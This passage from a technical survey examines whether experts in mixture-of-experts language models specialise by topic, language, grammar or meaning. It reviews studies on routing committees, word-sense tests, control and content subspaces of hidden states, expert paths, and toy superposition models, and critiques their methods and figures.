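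The largest share of the routing weight held by any committee is also close to what an equal split would give. Four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite hold 70.5%, but the model selects six experts per token, so any four would hold 66.7% if the six shared the weight equally. The underlying numbers are also hard to interpret. An appendix lists average contributions of 0.88, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78 for four experts in a single layer. The paper defines these as average softmax weights, but they cannot be, because softmax weights sum to 1 across a layer.

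Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups, to check that the result did not depend on exam questions. Small committees appeared again, but with mostly different members. Of the 14 layers listed for both kinds of text, one had the same committee for both and six had committees with no members in common. Membership also depended on $k$. When they made OLMoE select four experts instead of eight, only 17% of the original committee members remained.

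Wang and colleagues also blocked the committee in one DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked it in an early layer, and to 3% when they blocked it in a late one. They acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison, so these drops don't show that committee members matter more than other experts.

*DBES* (2026), which proposes metrics for expert specialisation, reaches a different conclusion about the Qwen family. It classes Qwen models as specialists and DeepSeek and GLM models as generalists. In a larger Qwen model than the one Wang and colleagues tested, the experts for medical text had a similarity of only about 0.2 to those for other domains from the first layer onwards. But on the paper's own specialisation score, every model has almost no specialisation in the first layer.

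### Hebrew and English

Language offers cleaner labels than topic, because a researcher can run the same content through a model in two languages. Bar Joseph and colleagues did this with 1,300 parallel passages in Hebrew and English, using Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. (Nemotron mixes transformer layers with Mamba layers, which process sequences by a different method.) Both models have 128 routed experts in each expert layer. For expert $i$, write $\bar p_i(\text{Hebrew})$ and $\bar p_i(\text{English})$ for the router's average probability on tokens of each language. The Language Specificity Index divides the difference between the two by their sum:

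$$\text{LSI}_i = \frac{\bar p_i(\text{Hebrew}) - \bar p_i(\text{English})}{\bar p_i(\text{Hebrew}) + \bar p_i(\text{English})}.$$

The index runs from −1 for an expert that receives only English to +1 for one that receives only Hebrew. Bar Joseph and colleagues call an expert Hebrew-specialised if its index is above 0.1, English-specialised if it is below −0.1, and shared if it is in between. An index of 0.1 means that the expert gets about 22% more weight from Hebrew than from English, so a "specialised" expert may still be used heavily for both languages. They also describe a check with cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20, but the counts in the main text use only 0.1.

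| Model | Hebrew | English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after further pre-training | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Qwen, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen, after further pre-training | 22 | 19 | 87 |

The corpus for the further pre-training was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The same Qwen base model had a similar split for Japanese, with 25 Japanese, 36 English and 67 shared experts.

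These counts are of expert numbers, not individual experts. Qwen has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in total, but Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the index across layers for each expert number. Expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are separate networks with the same number. If one receives mostly Hebrew tokens and the other mostly English, averaging may class both as shared.

Averaging across layers probably doesn't explain why Qwen looks more specialised than Nemotron. Qwen's figures average over 48 layers and Nemotron's over 23, and averaging over more layers should pull unrelated preferences closer to zero. Qwen also looks more specialised when the layers are compared one by one. The cosine between Hebrew and English expert usage has a mean of 0.724 in Qwen and 0.818 in Nemotron. It was lowest in the deepest layers, where both base models also sent Hebrew tokens to a narrower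 group of experts than English tokens.

Bar Joseph and colleagues interpret the shift towards shared experts as a move from sorting tokens by language to sorting them by function. The counts don't establish that the experts sort by function. An expert could receive equal amounts of Hebrew and English and still handle unrelated words in each. If both languages spread evenly over all the experts, every index would be zero and every cosine would be 1, whatever the individual tokens meant. The further pre-training included a load-balancing penalty, which encourages even use of the experts. In a trial without the penalty, routing stayed closer to that of the original model, so the penalty may have produced part of the shift.

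### A census of 2,041 experts

The studies so far started with labels for the text. In their SRA work, Ternovtsii and Bilak started with the experts and asked what each one's tokens had in common. They took one cosine-routed and one linear-routed model, with 1,024 experts each, and excluded seven experts that received no tokens. For each of the other 2,041, they ranked tokens by pointwise mutual information:

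$$\text{PMI}(t, i) = \log \frac{p(t, i)}{p(t)\,p(i)}.$$

Here $p(t,i)$ is the probability that a routing choice pairs token $t$ with expert $i$. The score is high when the pair occurs more often than expected from the separate frequencies of the token and the expert, which keeps very common words from topping every list.

Three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored how well each expert's top ten tokens belonged together, on a scale from 1 to 10. They used the same rubric, with expert numbers hidden and the order shuffled. Each judge was fairly consistent when it scored the same lists twice (correlations of 0.84 to 0.93), but some were stricter than others. Gemini's scores for the cosine-routed model averaged 7.32, while Claude's averaged 5.95. The paper gives no scores for randomly assembled lists, which would have shown how low an incoherent expert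 should score.

The judges classed 44–54% of experts as syntactic (handling punctuation, suffixes or function words), 18–37% as semantic (handling topical categories) and 18–32% as mixed. These proportions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of router.

A full census gives a better idea of how common each kind of expert is than examples do, since examples can be picked for their appeal. Elsewhere in the paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak list experts with clear themes, such as one that takes "tropical", "Hurricane", "storm" and "cyclone". They also trace the first-layer routing of the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." The words "film", "released" and "December" go to experts whose listed tokens fit them. But the top expert for "1995" is listed with "Tri", "cost" and "red", and the top expert for "positive" with "is", "Bell" and "Mah".

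The judges saw tokens without context, which may have inflated the syntactic share. One of OLMoE's experts closes brackets in LaTeX, for example, but its top tokens would look like ordinary punctuation. The census also counts every expert once, however many tokens it receives, so the percentages do not measure how much of the text passes through syntactic experts.

The paper concludes that most specialisation is syntactic, which a figure of 44% would not support, and that this finding held across datasets. However, the complete census covers only one random seed on WikiText-103, and the paper gives no breakdown into syntactic and semantic experts for its experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

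### What the automatic metrics measure

Asking language models to judge thousands of lists is expensive, so researchers would like a formula that does the same job. Ternovtsii and Bilak's Internal Cohesion takes an expert's top 20 tokens, turns each into a vector $v$ with a separate small language model, and averages the cosine over all 190 pairs:

$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{190} \sum_{a<b} \cos(v_a, v_b).$$

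They also report External Purity, which has almost the same definition: the average pairwise cosine of an expert's top 20 tokens according to the separate model. Two metrics with that definition should give equal values, but the cosine-routed model scores 0.232 on cohesion and 0.362 on purity. The calculations must differ in some way the definitions omit, perhaps in the choice of the 20 tokens. External Purity is hard to interpret until that difference is clear.

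Internal Cohesion is more seriously flawed because it barely correlates with the judges' scores. The correlation was between −0.05 and −0.14, depending on the judge, and explained less than 2% of the variation. It was also in the wrong direction, with more cohesive experts scoring slightly lower. This may be because the vectors mainly capture similarity of meaning. A judge who recognises the grammatical pattern will find a list of suffixes coherent, but the suffixes have little meaning to compare.

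Vocabulary entropy did better. For an expert that receives token $t$ with probability $p(t \mid i)$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_t p(t \mid i) \log p(t \mid i),$$

which Ternovtsii and Bilak rescale to run from 0 to 1. Low values mean that a few tokens make up most of the expert's intake. The correlation with judged coherence was between −0.13 and −0.35, so experts with narrower vocabularies tended to look more coherent. Even the strongest of these correlations explains only 12% of the variation. Entropy ignores what the tokens are. An expert that receives "April", "May", "June" and "July" in equal amounts has the same entropy as one that receives "April", "of", "Smith" and a bracket.

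Mutual information summarises a whole layer instead of a single expert. It averages the PMI score over all pairs of token $T$ and expert $E$, weighted by how often they occur:

$$I(T; E) = \sum_{t,i} p(t,i) \log \frac{p(t,i)}{p(t)\,p(i)}.$$

The measure is zero when knowing the token doesn't help predict which expert the router will choose, and it rises as each token goes more consistently to the same experts. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, it was 0.515 for the cosine router and 0.512 for the linear one. Ternovtsii and Bilak use it to measure monosemanticity, but it is closer to a measure of the context-independent routing that *OpenMoE* described. A hash router, which assigns each vocabulary item to an expert by a fixed arithmetic rule, would score very high on it, even though its groups of words would have nothing to do with meaning.

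## Controlled changes to the input

Legal and biological texts differ in vocabulary, grammar and sentence length as well as subject, and a routing log can't show which of these differences the router responds to. Researchers can remove some of them by choosing the input. For example, they can use the word "bank" in one sentence about rivers and another about loans. A router that used only token identity would pick the same experts for "bank" both times. If it picks different ones, it must have received information from the surrounding words.

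That information need not be about meaning, since the two sentences also differ in other ways. The test therefore needs a second pair of sentences in which the context changes but the word keeps its sense. The test gives evidence that the router responds to the word's sense only if the selected experts change more in the first pair than in the second.

### Same word, different sense

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routers respond to meaning in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. Their first experiment used about 1,000 sentence pairs from Words-in-Context (WiC), a benchmark in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word, in either the same sense or different ones. For example, "carry" has different senses when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. A second experiment used SWORDS, a benchmark of word substitutions,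 to keep the sentence and change the word. In "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, while replacing it with "notable" changes it. If the router responds to meaning, "glorious" should share more experts with "splendid" than with "notable".

Each experiment helps make up for a weakness in the other. Two WiC sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be closer in subject, so the router could be responding to the subject rather than the word's sense. The SWORDS experiment rules this out by keeping the rest of the sentence the same, but its replacement words differ in frequency and in how naturally they fit.

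Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the target word in its context, and they wrote the start of the model's answer themselves so that the text ended on that word. The repetition matters because a token's vector contains no information from later tokens. In "you must carry your camping gear", the word "carry" comes before "gear", which settles its sense, but the repeated "carry" comes after the whole sentence. However, asking for a definition directs the model to the word's meaning, so the experiments may overstate how much sense affects routing in ordinary text.

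The six models vary widely in size and in how many experts they select. If a model selects $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each of two inputs, the two selections share $k^2/N$ experts on average.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Routed experts selected | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 6 of 64 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 |
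| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 | 1 of 128 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 670 | 8 of 256 | 0.25 |

To compare these models, Olson and colleagues corrected the number of shared experts, $o$, for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The score is 1 when the two selections are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as random selections would. Six shared experts out of eight in DeepSeek-R1 give 0.74, and one out of two in Mixtral gives 0.33. The correction for chance assumes that all experts are used equally often. When they aren't, chance overlap is higher for both kinds of pair, so the comparison between them still holds.

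In all six models, the two inputs shared more experts when the meaning stayed the same. The difference was statistically significant in both experiments ($p < 0.001$ for WiC, averaged over layers, and $p < 0.0001$ for SWORDS), but small. Olson and colleagues give its size only in a chart, on a scale marked from 0 to 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 is less than half an expert out of eight. Meaning affects which experts these routers choose, but most of the selection stays the same when the meaning changes.

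The gap was widest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The Llama results were noisy, as expected when a model selects a single routed expert and each pair can only match or not. The gap also tended to grow with model size, although Llama-4-Scout showed a pronounced effect with only 109 billion parameters. Six models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from other causes, and the two largest also have the most experts.

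In a smaller, uncontrolled study, Olson and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a simulated science task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each represents one concept. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and these tokens went mostly to a small group of experts. Olson and colleagues interpret this as specialisation by pattern of thought. But another feature was active on "combining", "formatted" and "rejected", which have no obvious meaning in common, and these words also had the same top five experts as each other. Tokens that activate the same feature have partly similar vectors, which may be enough to explain why they share experts.

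*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) held the token fixed in another way, by recording which experts a model used while producing a particular token, such as the marker that ends a reply. In a Qwen model that had answered ten mathematics problems, the routes for this marker still grouped by problem, with less than 5% mixing between problems. This is strong evidence that token identity doesn't determine routing. It doesn't isolate the effect of word sense, because the entire preceding text differed between problems.

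### Word frequency and the word "bank"

Ternovtsii and Bilak ran two controlled tests on ST-MoE, their cosine-routed model with single-neuron experts. One addresses an objection to grammatical specialisation. Function words such as "the" and "of" are also the most common words, so a router that sorted tokens purely by frequency would appear to sort them by grammar. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore selected the 50 most frequent content words, including "time", "city" and "Australian". These words should lie near the function words in routing space if the router sorts by frequency, and near the rarer content words if it sorts by grammar.

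To compare the two groupings, they used the silhouette score. For a token whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The silhouette score approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is about 0 when they overlap. Grouping by grammar scored higher than grouping by frequency in all eight layers, and its lead tended to grow with depth (rank correlation 0.81). A further test compared 15 function words with 15 content words, paired so that the frequencies in each pair differed by less than a factor of two. The router still separated the function words from the content words in every layer, with silhouette scores between 0.18 and 0.46.

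Frequency alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The reported $p$-values are all below 0.001, although counting over 200 random relabellings cannot establish a value below about 0.005. Still, the result had the same direction in every layer. Grammar had the stronger effect even in the first layer, which conflicts with the paper's own summary that early layers separate tokens by frequency. Because the test groups words by grammar, it puts "city" and "Australian" together and cannot show whether the router distinguishes their meanings.

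To test the effect of meaning, Ternovtsii and Bilak used a single word, "bank", in the phrases "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". They compared the four experts selected for the word in each context, in each of three passes. In each of the first two passes, the contexts shared one of the seven experts used between them, a Jaccard similarity of 14.3%. In the third, they shared two of six, or 33.3%. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic".

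The test doesn't compare contexts that use the word in the same sense. "Muddy river bank" and "grassy canal bank" might also share only one expert, and then the low overlap would show that context affects routing but not that word sense does. The three passes aren't independent evidence either, because this model mostly reuses the same experts from pass to pass. One shared expert is also far more than chance, since two random sets of four experts from 1,024 share 0.016 on average. Some of the routing probably still depends on the token itself, or else a few experts are selected in every context.

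*MoVE* (2026) includes the missing baseline, comparing changes of sense with control changes that preserve the sense, though its router weights memory slots rather than experts. With fewer than ten words of context, the two kinds of change often altered the routing by similar amounts. With a full paragraph, for words including "bank", the control change had less effect while the change of sense still had a large one. Changes of grammatical role could be distinguished from the control with less context. Even in short contexts, switching "watch" between noun and verb altered the routing by 0.162, against 0.074 for the control. If ST-MoE behaves similarly, three words of context are too few to test for sense.

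### When the meaning stays and the routing changes

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue the contrary case in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They hold that specialisation is a by-product of how a model arranges its hidden states, another name for the token vectors inside the network. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be two hidden states and $P$ the matrix whose rows are the experts' vectors. Because a linear router only multiplies by $P$, the gap between the two sets of scores has a limit:

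$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the most that $P$ can stretch any vector. As the hidden states approach each other, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the scores must converge. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most.

Measurements on five models agreed with the bound. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. By these measurements, similar hidden states are not necessary for similar expert use, although the paper's abstract calls them "necessary and sufficient". Small differences can also change which experts are selected when several have nearly equal scores. Keeping only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions rarely changed the top-ranked expert but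 changed the sixth-ranked one for more than 40% of tokens.

They ran "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in an everyday context and in a coding context. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, and later layers increasingly used different ones. This contradicts *OpenMoE*, which reported that routing does not depend on context. They attribute that earlier result to insufficient training of the OpenMoE model, but did not test this explanation. Shuffling or reversing the tokens of a text, which keeps the words but destroys the sentences, made the routers less confident in their top choice.

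Duplicated inputs are the most direct challenge to a semantic account. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick repeated unrelated texts up to 12 times and compared which experts the model used for each. With more repetition, expert use for texts from different domains became more similar, approaching the level found within a single domain. Repetition doesn't change what a text is about, but it strengthened a direction that all the hidden states shared. The model still distinguished the texts, since in the paper's examples it continued them differently even after 32 repetitions. The convergence could also have a functional explanation. After a dozen repetitions, a model can continue any text by copying, so the routing may have converged because the model was doing the same task for every text.

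They also found that routing changes when a model switches from processing a prompt to generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts as prompts, but the patterns diverged as the model generated its answer. In another test, they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them based on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the average negative log probability by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but by much more once the text included answers.

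Their explanation is that gpt-oss-20b opens almost every response with the same few words, such as "We need to", so its last layers would prepare the same output whatever the prompt. In line with this, removing the fixed formatting around the prompt weakened the effect, and a model without a reasoning phase didn't show it to a comparable degree. If they are right, the late layers route by what the model is about to write, and a log made from prompts alone could miss specialisation that appears during writing. This limitation applies to the standing committees, which came from exam prompts.

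In a final comparison, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. When different models answered the same question, these sets overlapped by about 60%, no more than when one model answered different questions. The researchers see this as a sign that routing is hard for humans to interpret. But the sets overlapped much more when one model answered the same question twice. Changing only the question therefore lowered the overlap, so content did affect routing. Changing only the model that wrote the solution lowered it by about as much, perhaps because models differ in wording and style.

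### Whether geometry and meaning are rival explanations

A router computes its scores only from the hidden state. Once we know the hidden state, knowing the text's meaning, words, grammar or language can't improve our prediction of the routing. The same is true of every later part of the network, including the final prediction of the next word. So routing that follows geometry can also follow meaning. Changing a word's sense can alter its hidden state, which can change the choice of experts. Olson and colleagues' results suggest that this happens to a small extent.

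The two accounts make different predictions only when hidden states change for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as repetition or a fixed opening phrase. These cases show that people cannot infer that inputs have similar meanings just because they use similar experts. Meaning may still be one of several influences on routing, along with token identity, style and the coming output.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also claim that specialisation is a property of the representation, not the router. Their bound doesn't fully support this, because it limits how much the scores can differ but doesn't determine which differences between hidden states affect the choice of expert. For example, a router with the expert vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ sends the hidden states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to different experts. Changing only the expert vectors, to $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, sends both hidden states to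 the first expert.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's analysis of load balancing gives an example of a router learning to ignore part of the hidden state. Each hidden state can be written as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to the whole batch and $\xi_i$ differs from token to token. The scores are then $P\mu + P\xi_i$. If $P\mu$ is larger for some experts than for others, it raises their scores for every token and unbalances the load. The balancing penalty therefore pushes the router towards making $P\mu$ equal for all experts, so that it no longer affects how they rank. If every text in a small batch is computer code, $\mu$ may contain the information that identifies it as code. They suggest that this explains Qiu and colleagues' finding that experts specialise less when training software balances the load over small batches.

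The router of gpt-oss-20b did suppress the shared direction. Two models trained without the penalty didn't show the same pattern, but they were also trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), so the penalty may not be the cause of the difference.

### What a router cannot see

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) divide a hidden state into the part that affects a linear router's scores, which they call control, and the part that doesn't, which they call content.

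For example, a layer might have two experts with vectors $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $w_2 = (1, 1, 0)$, and receive the hidden state $h = (2, 1, 5)$. The experts' scores are then 2 and 3. Replacing the 5 with any other number leaves both scores unchanged, because both expert vectors have a zero in that position. The control part is therefore $(2, 1, 0)$ and the content part is $(0, 0, 5)$. The selected expert still receives the whole vector, including the 5.

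In general, let $P$ have one row for each of $N$ experts and $D$ columns, one for each number in the hidden state. The combinations of its rows, called their span, fill a space of at most $N$ dimensions. Every hidden state splits in exactly one way into a part inside that space and a part perpendicular to it:

$$h = h_{\text{control}} + h_{\text{content}}, \qquad P h_{\text{content}} = 0.$$

The second equation holds because a vector perpendicular to every row has a dot product of zero with each row. With 64 experts and a width of 2,048, at least $2{,}048 - 64 = 1{,}984$ directions cannot affect the router's choice. In all six models that Ye and colleagues studied, most directions have no effect on that choice.

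| Model | Width | Experts per layer | Directions unseen (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 2,848 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 1,920 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 1,474 |

The split is exact for the vector that the router multiplies, which in most models is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Cosine routers also have directions that don't affect which experts they select. ST-MoE, for example, projects 1,024 numbers down to 64 before comparing angles, which leaves at least 960 such directions.

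Ye and colleagues tested what each part encodes by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a vector. Probes on the control part identified the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the content part reached about 67% for the current layer and 65–75% for the next. Language, token identity and position in the text were mostly recoverable from the content part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn content into the control signal for the next layer, and that routing in the middle of the network mostly does not depend on surface features.

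The content part cannot influence the current choice, yet it predicts that choice 67% of the time because it carries information correlated with the control part. Correlational evidence can therefore mislead about what causes a choice.

The conclusion about surface features is less secure because the content part is much larger than the control part. In gpt-oss-20b, the control part has at most 32 dimensions and the content part at least 2,848, so a probe would probably recover more about almost anything from the content part. A fair test would compare the control part with random subspaces of the same size, but Ye and colleagues don't report that comparison for these probes.

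Ye and colleagues also found that the control part changes much more from one layer to the next than the content part, which has a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90 between adjacent layers. They describe this as control that rotates, but each layer has its own router and therefore its own control space. Even if a token's hidden state didn't change, projecting it into two different small spaces could give very different vectors.

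### Why paths look cleaner than single experts

If each layer sorts tokens differently, a sequence of experts can be more specific than any single expert in it. Suppose an expert in one layer receives words for times and body parts, and an expert in the next receives words for times and colours. Both experts are polysemantic, but only words for times pass through both.

*RouterInterp* independently supports the premise that single experts are polysemantic. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, it took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the expert's selection and assigned each one to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 10.8 for OLMoE. The features of a single-domain expert would all fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them across about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore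 somewhat related in meaning, but much less closely than a label like "the medical expert" implies.

Ye and colleagues defined a token's path as its top expert in each of several consecutive layers. They recorded paths for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Ye and colleagues describe these as representative of thousands of similar groups. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also reports paths that mainly handle names, punctuation, time expressions or verbs of speech, both in ordinary models and in its own design, where neighbouring layers share a router.

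Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons that introduce a list, separate hours from minutes or mark a variable's type in Python followed visibly different paths. The word-sense problem applies here too. The Python colons appear in code and the time separators appear between digits, so the paths may reflect those surroundings as much as the colon's function.

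To test whether the control part is responsible for the grouping, they divided tokens into 32 clusters per layer by control part, by content part and by whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that stayed in matching clusters across the nine layers, and took ten tokens from each of 100 groups. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable under all three methods. Ten tokens from a control group included 4.3 different vocabulary items on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 1.1 for content, where the groups mostly repeated a single token. This is good evidence that the control part, which the router reads, is less tied to token identity than the rest of the hidden state. The paper's abstract also claims that control groups are more monosemantic, but this test doesn't show that, because nearly all groups of every kind were rated interpretable.

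Ye and colleagues also did not put single experts through that screening, so the comparison between experts and paths rests on examples and earlier work. Paths also have an advantage because they divide tokens into much smaller groups, which will often look coherent. One layer of gpt-oss-20b sorts tokens into 32 groups, but nine layers allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion.

With enough layers, the groups of tokens that share a path shrink to single tokens. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* measured the entropy of full paths in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, using about 7 million tokens. The entropy was 22.2 bits under ordinary routing, compared with about 22.7 bits if every token had taken a different path, so most full paths in that sample were probably close to unique. A path is a useful category only when researchers restrict it to a few layers, and their choice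 of layers partly determines how specific its meaning appears.

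## Reading an expert's function from its weights and neurons

Researchers can find out what an expert contributes by reading its parameters or recording the activity of its neurons, whereas routing records and controlled inputs show what enters it. Parameters are easiest to read in a rank-1 expert, because its output is always a multiple of its write vector.

### The Semantic Dictionary

Ternovtsii and Bilak decode each expert of ST-MoE in three steps:

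1. Take the expert's write vector, a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the ten tokens with the highest scores.

They call the resulting lists the Semantic Dictionary. The method comes from earlier work on ordinary feed-forward layers, and they don't claim it is new.

| Layer and expert | Words listed | Label |
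|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, expert 760 | before, after, prior, earlier | Temporal sequence |
| Layer 5, expert 733 | London, Paris, Berlin, Rome | European capitals |
| Layer 3, expert 71 | six, three, four, five, eight | Cardinal numbers |
| Layer 6, expert 224 | trouble, pain, disease, surgery | Medical/adversity |
| Layer 6, expert 88 | -ing, -ed, -ly, -tion, -ment | Suffixes |
| Layer 0, expert 12 | the, comma, period, of, and | "Garbage collector" |

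Most experts' word lists are more mixed than these. Ternovtsii and Bilak sorted all 8,192 experts by hand and found that about 15% (some 1,230) were clear specialists, whose ten words belonged to one category. Another 8% responded to one concept and promoted another, such as verb stems and suffixes. Catch-alls for very common tokens and tokenizer artifacts made up 12%. The remaining 65% (about 5,300) were "moderately polysemantic".

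This tally contradicts the phrase "monosemantic by construction", which appears in the same abstract as the 15% figure. An expert can write in a single direction and still promote words for unrelated concepts. For example, suppose an expert's write vector is $(0, 2)$ and the unembedding matrix holds $(0.1, 0.9)$ for "before", $(0.3, 0.8)$ for "after", $(-0.5, 0.7)$ for "copper" and $(0.9, -0.2)$ for "river". The scores are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and −0.4, so the expert promotes "copper" almost as strongly as the two words about time. Training can make the promoted words related, but by Ternovtsii and Bilak's count, they were clearly related for fewer than one expert in six.

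The percentages are rough, because Ternovtsii and Bilak don't say where "moderately polysemantic" begins, whether a second person sorted the lists, or how often the top ten words for a random direction would look coherent. The dictionary alone also can't establish the 8% category, because a write vector doesn't show what the expert reads.

The dictionary is less reliable for early layers. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix shows an expert's direct effect on the final scores, but seven more layers can use and transform a layer-0 expert's output. Herbst and colleagues consider such projections too noisy in early layers and rely on them only from the middle of a network onwards. Ternovtsii and Bilak do show that the projection captures meaningful information. They projected the residual stream before and after each routing pass in a smaller, undertrained model, and the probability of the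 correct next token rose at every pass in every layer. But this test measures the combined output of the selected experts, so it can't validate the dictionary entry for any one of them.

They also grouped the experts automatically. For each expert, they averaged the embedding vectors of its ten words, then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and leaves isolated points unassigned. It found 20 clusters beyond the categories they had identified by hand, including small integers (36 experts), modern years (18), auxiliary verbs (13) and verbs of creation (7). Five clusters were for numbers: 1–9, 11–18, 20–30, ordinal words and ordinal suffixes.

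The algorithm left 73.5% of the experts, about 6,000, without a cluster. Some of these may not be polysemantic, since an expert with a clear function that no other expert shares would also be isolated. Still, most of the dictionary's entries fit no clean category in either the manual sorting or the clustering. Even a clean entry is only a hypothesis about what the expert does in one trained model. Ternovtsii and Bilak went on to test such hypotheses by intervention in ten categories.

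### Superposition in a toy model

Full-sized experts have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so no single vector summarises their output. These experts might still be easier to read than ordinary feed-forward networks if dividing a layer into experts reduced superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in a toy setting where they knew every concept in advance.

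Each input was a list of 100 numbers, one per concept, most of them zero. A dense model compressed the list to 20 numbers and produced a reconstruction from them. The mixture models had the same 20 dimensions in total, but split them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues estimated how many concepts each model stored per dimension, where a value above 1 indicates superposition. The dense model scored highest, and the scores fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose.

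The mixture models had cleaner storage, but the dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This weakens the abstract's suggestion that mixture models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

The abstract also credits network sparsity, the share of experts that are active. But the models in this comparison used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so they differed in the number and size of their experts and hardly at all in sparsity.

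The measure of superposition has a problem of its own. For $E$ experts with weight matrices $W^e$ and $m$ dimensions each, of which the model selects $k$, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Chaudhari and colleagues define $p_e$ as the probability that the model uses expert $e$, which would sum to $k$ over all experts. They also define it as the expert's average rescaled weight, which would sum to 1. If they used the weights, the formula divides by $k$ once too often. Since $k$ was 1, 2 and 5 in the three models, the score would then fall as experts were added even if superposition stayed the same.

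A second set of experiments varied the importance and rarity of one concept. Dense toy models switch abruptly between ignoring a concept, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. In the mixture-of-experts models these changes were gradual, and one expert usually represented the most important concept cleanly.

Even in this simplified setting, many experts represented no concept cleanly. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each from ordinary random starting values. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 cleanly represented none, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. When the router initially assigned each expert its own set of concepts, the number with none fell to 335. The models had a single layer and no attention, and their inputs were far simpler than language because the concepts occurred independently of one another.

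Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that concepts don't interfere with each other, not that each neuron responds to only one concept. For example, two concepts stored in the perpendicular directions $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$ don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Less superposition therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret individual neurons.

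### Probing for neurons that track one concept

Herbst and colleagues looked for readable neurons in real language models. They compared six mixture models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, using sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons predict whether a token has some property. Write $h_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, and let $y$ be 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the rest. The method ranks neurons by the gap between their average activations,

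$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|,$$

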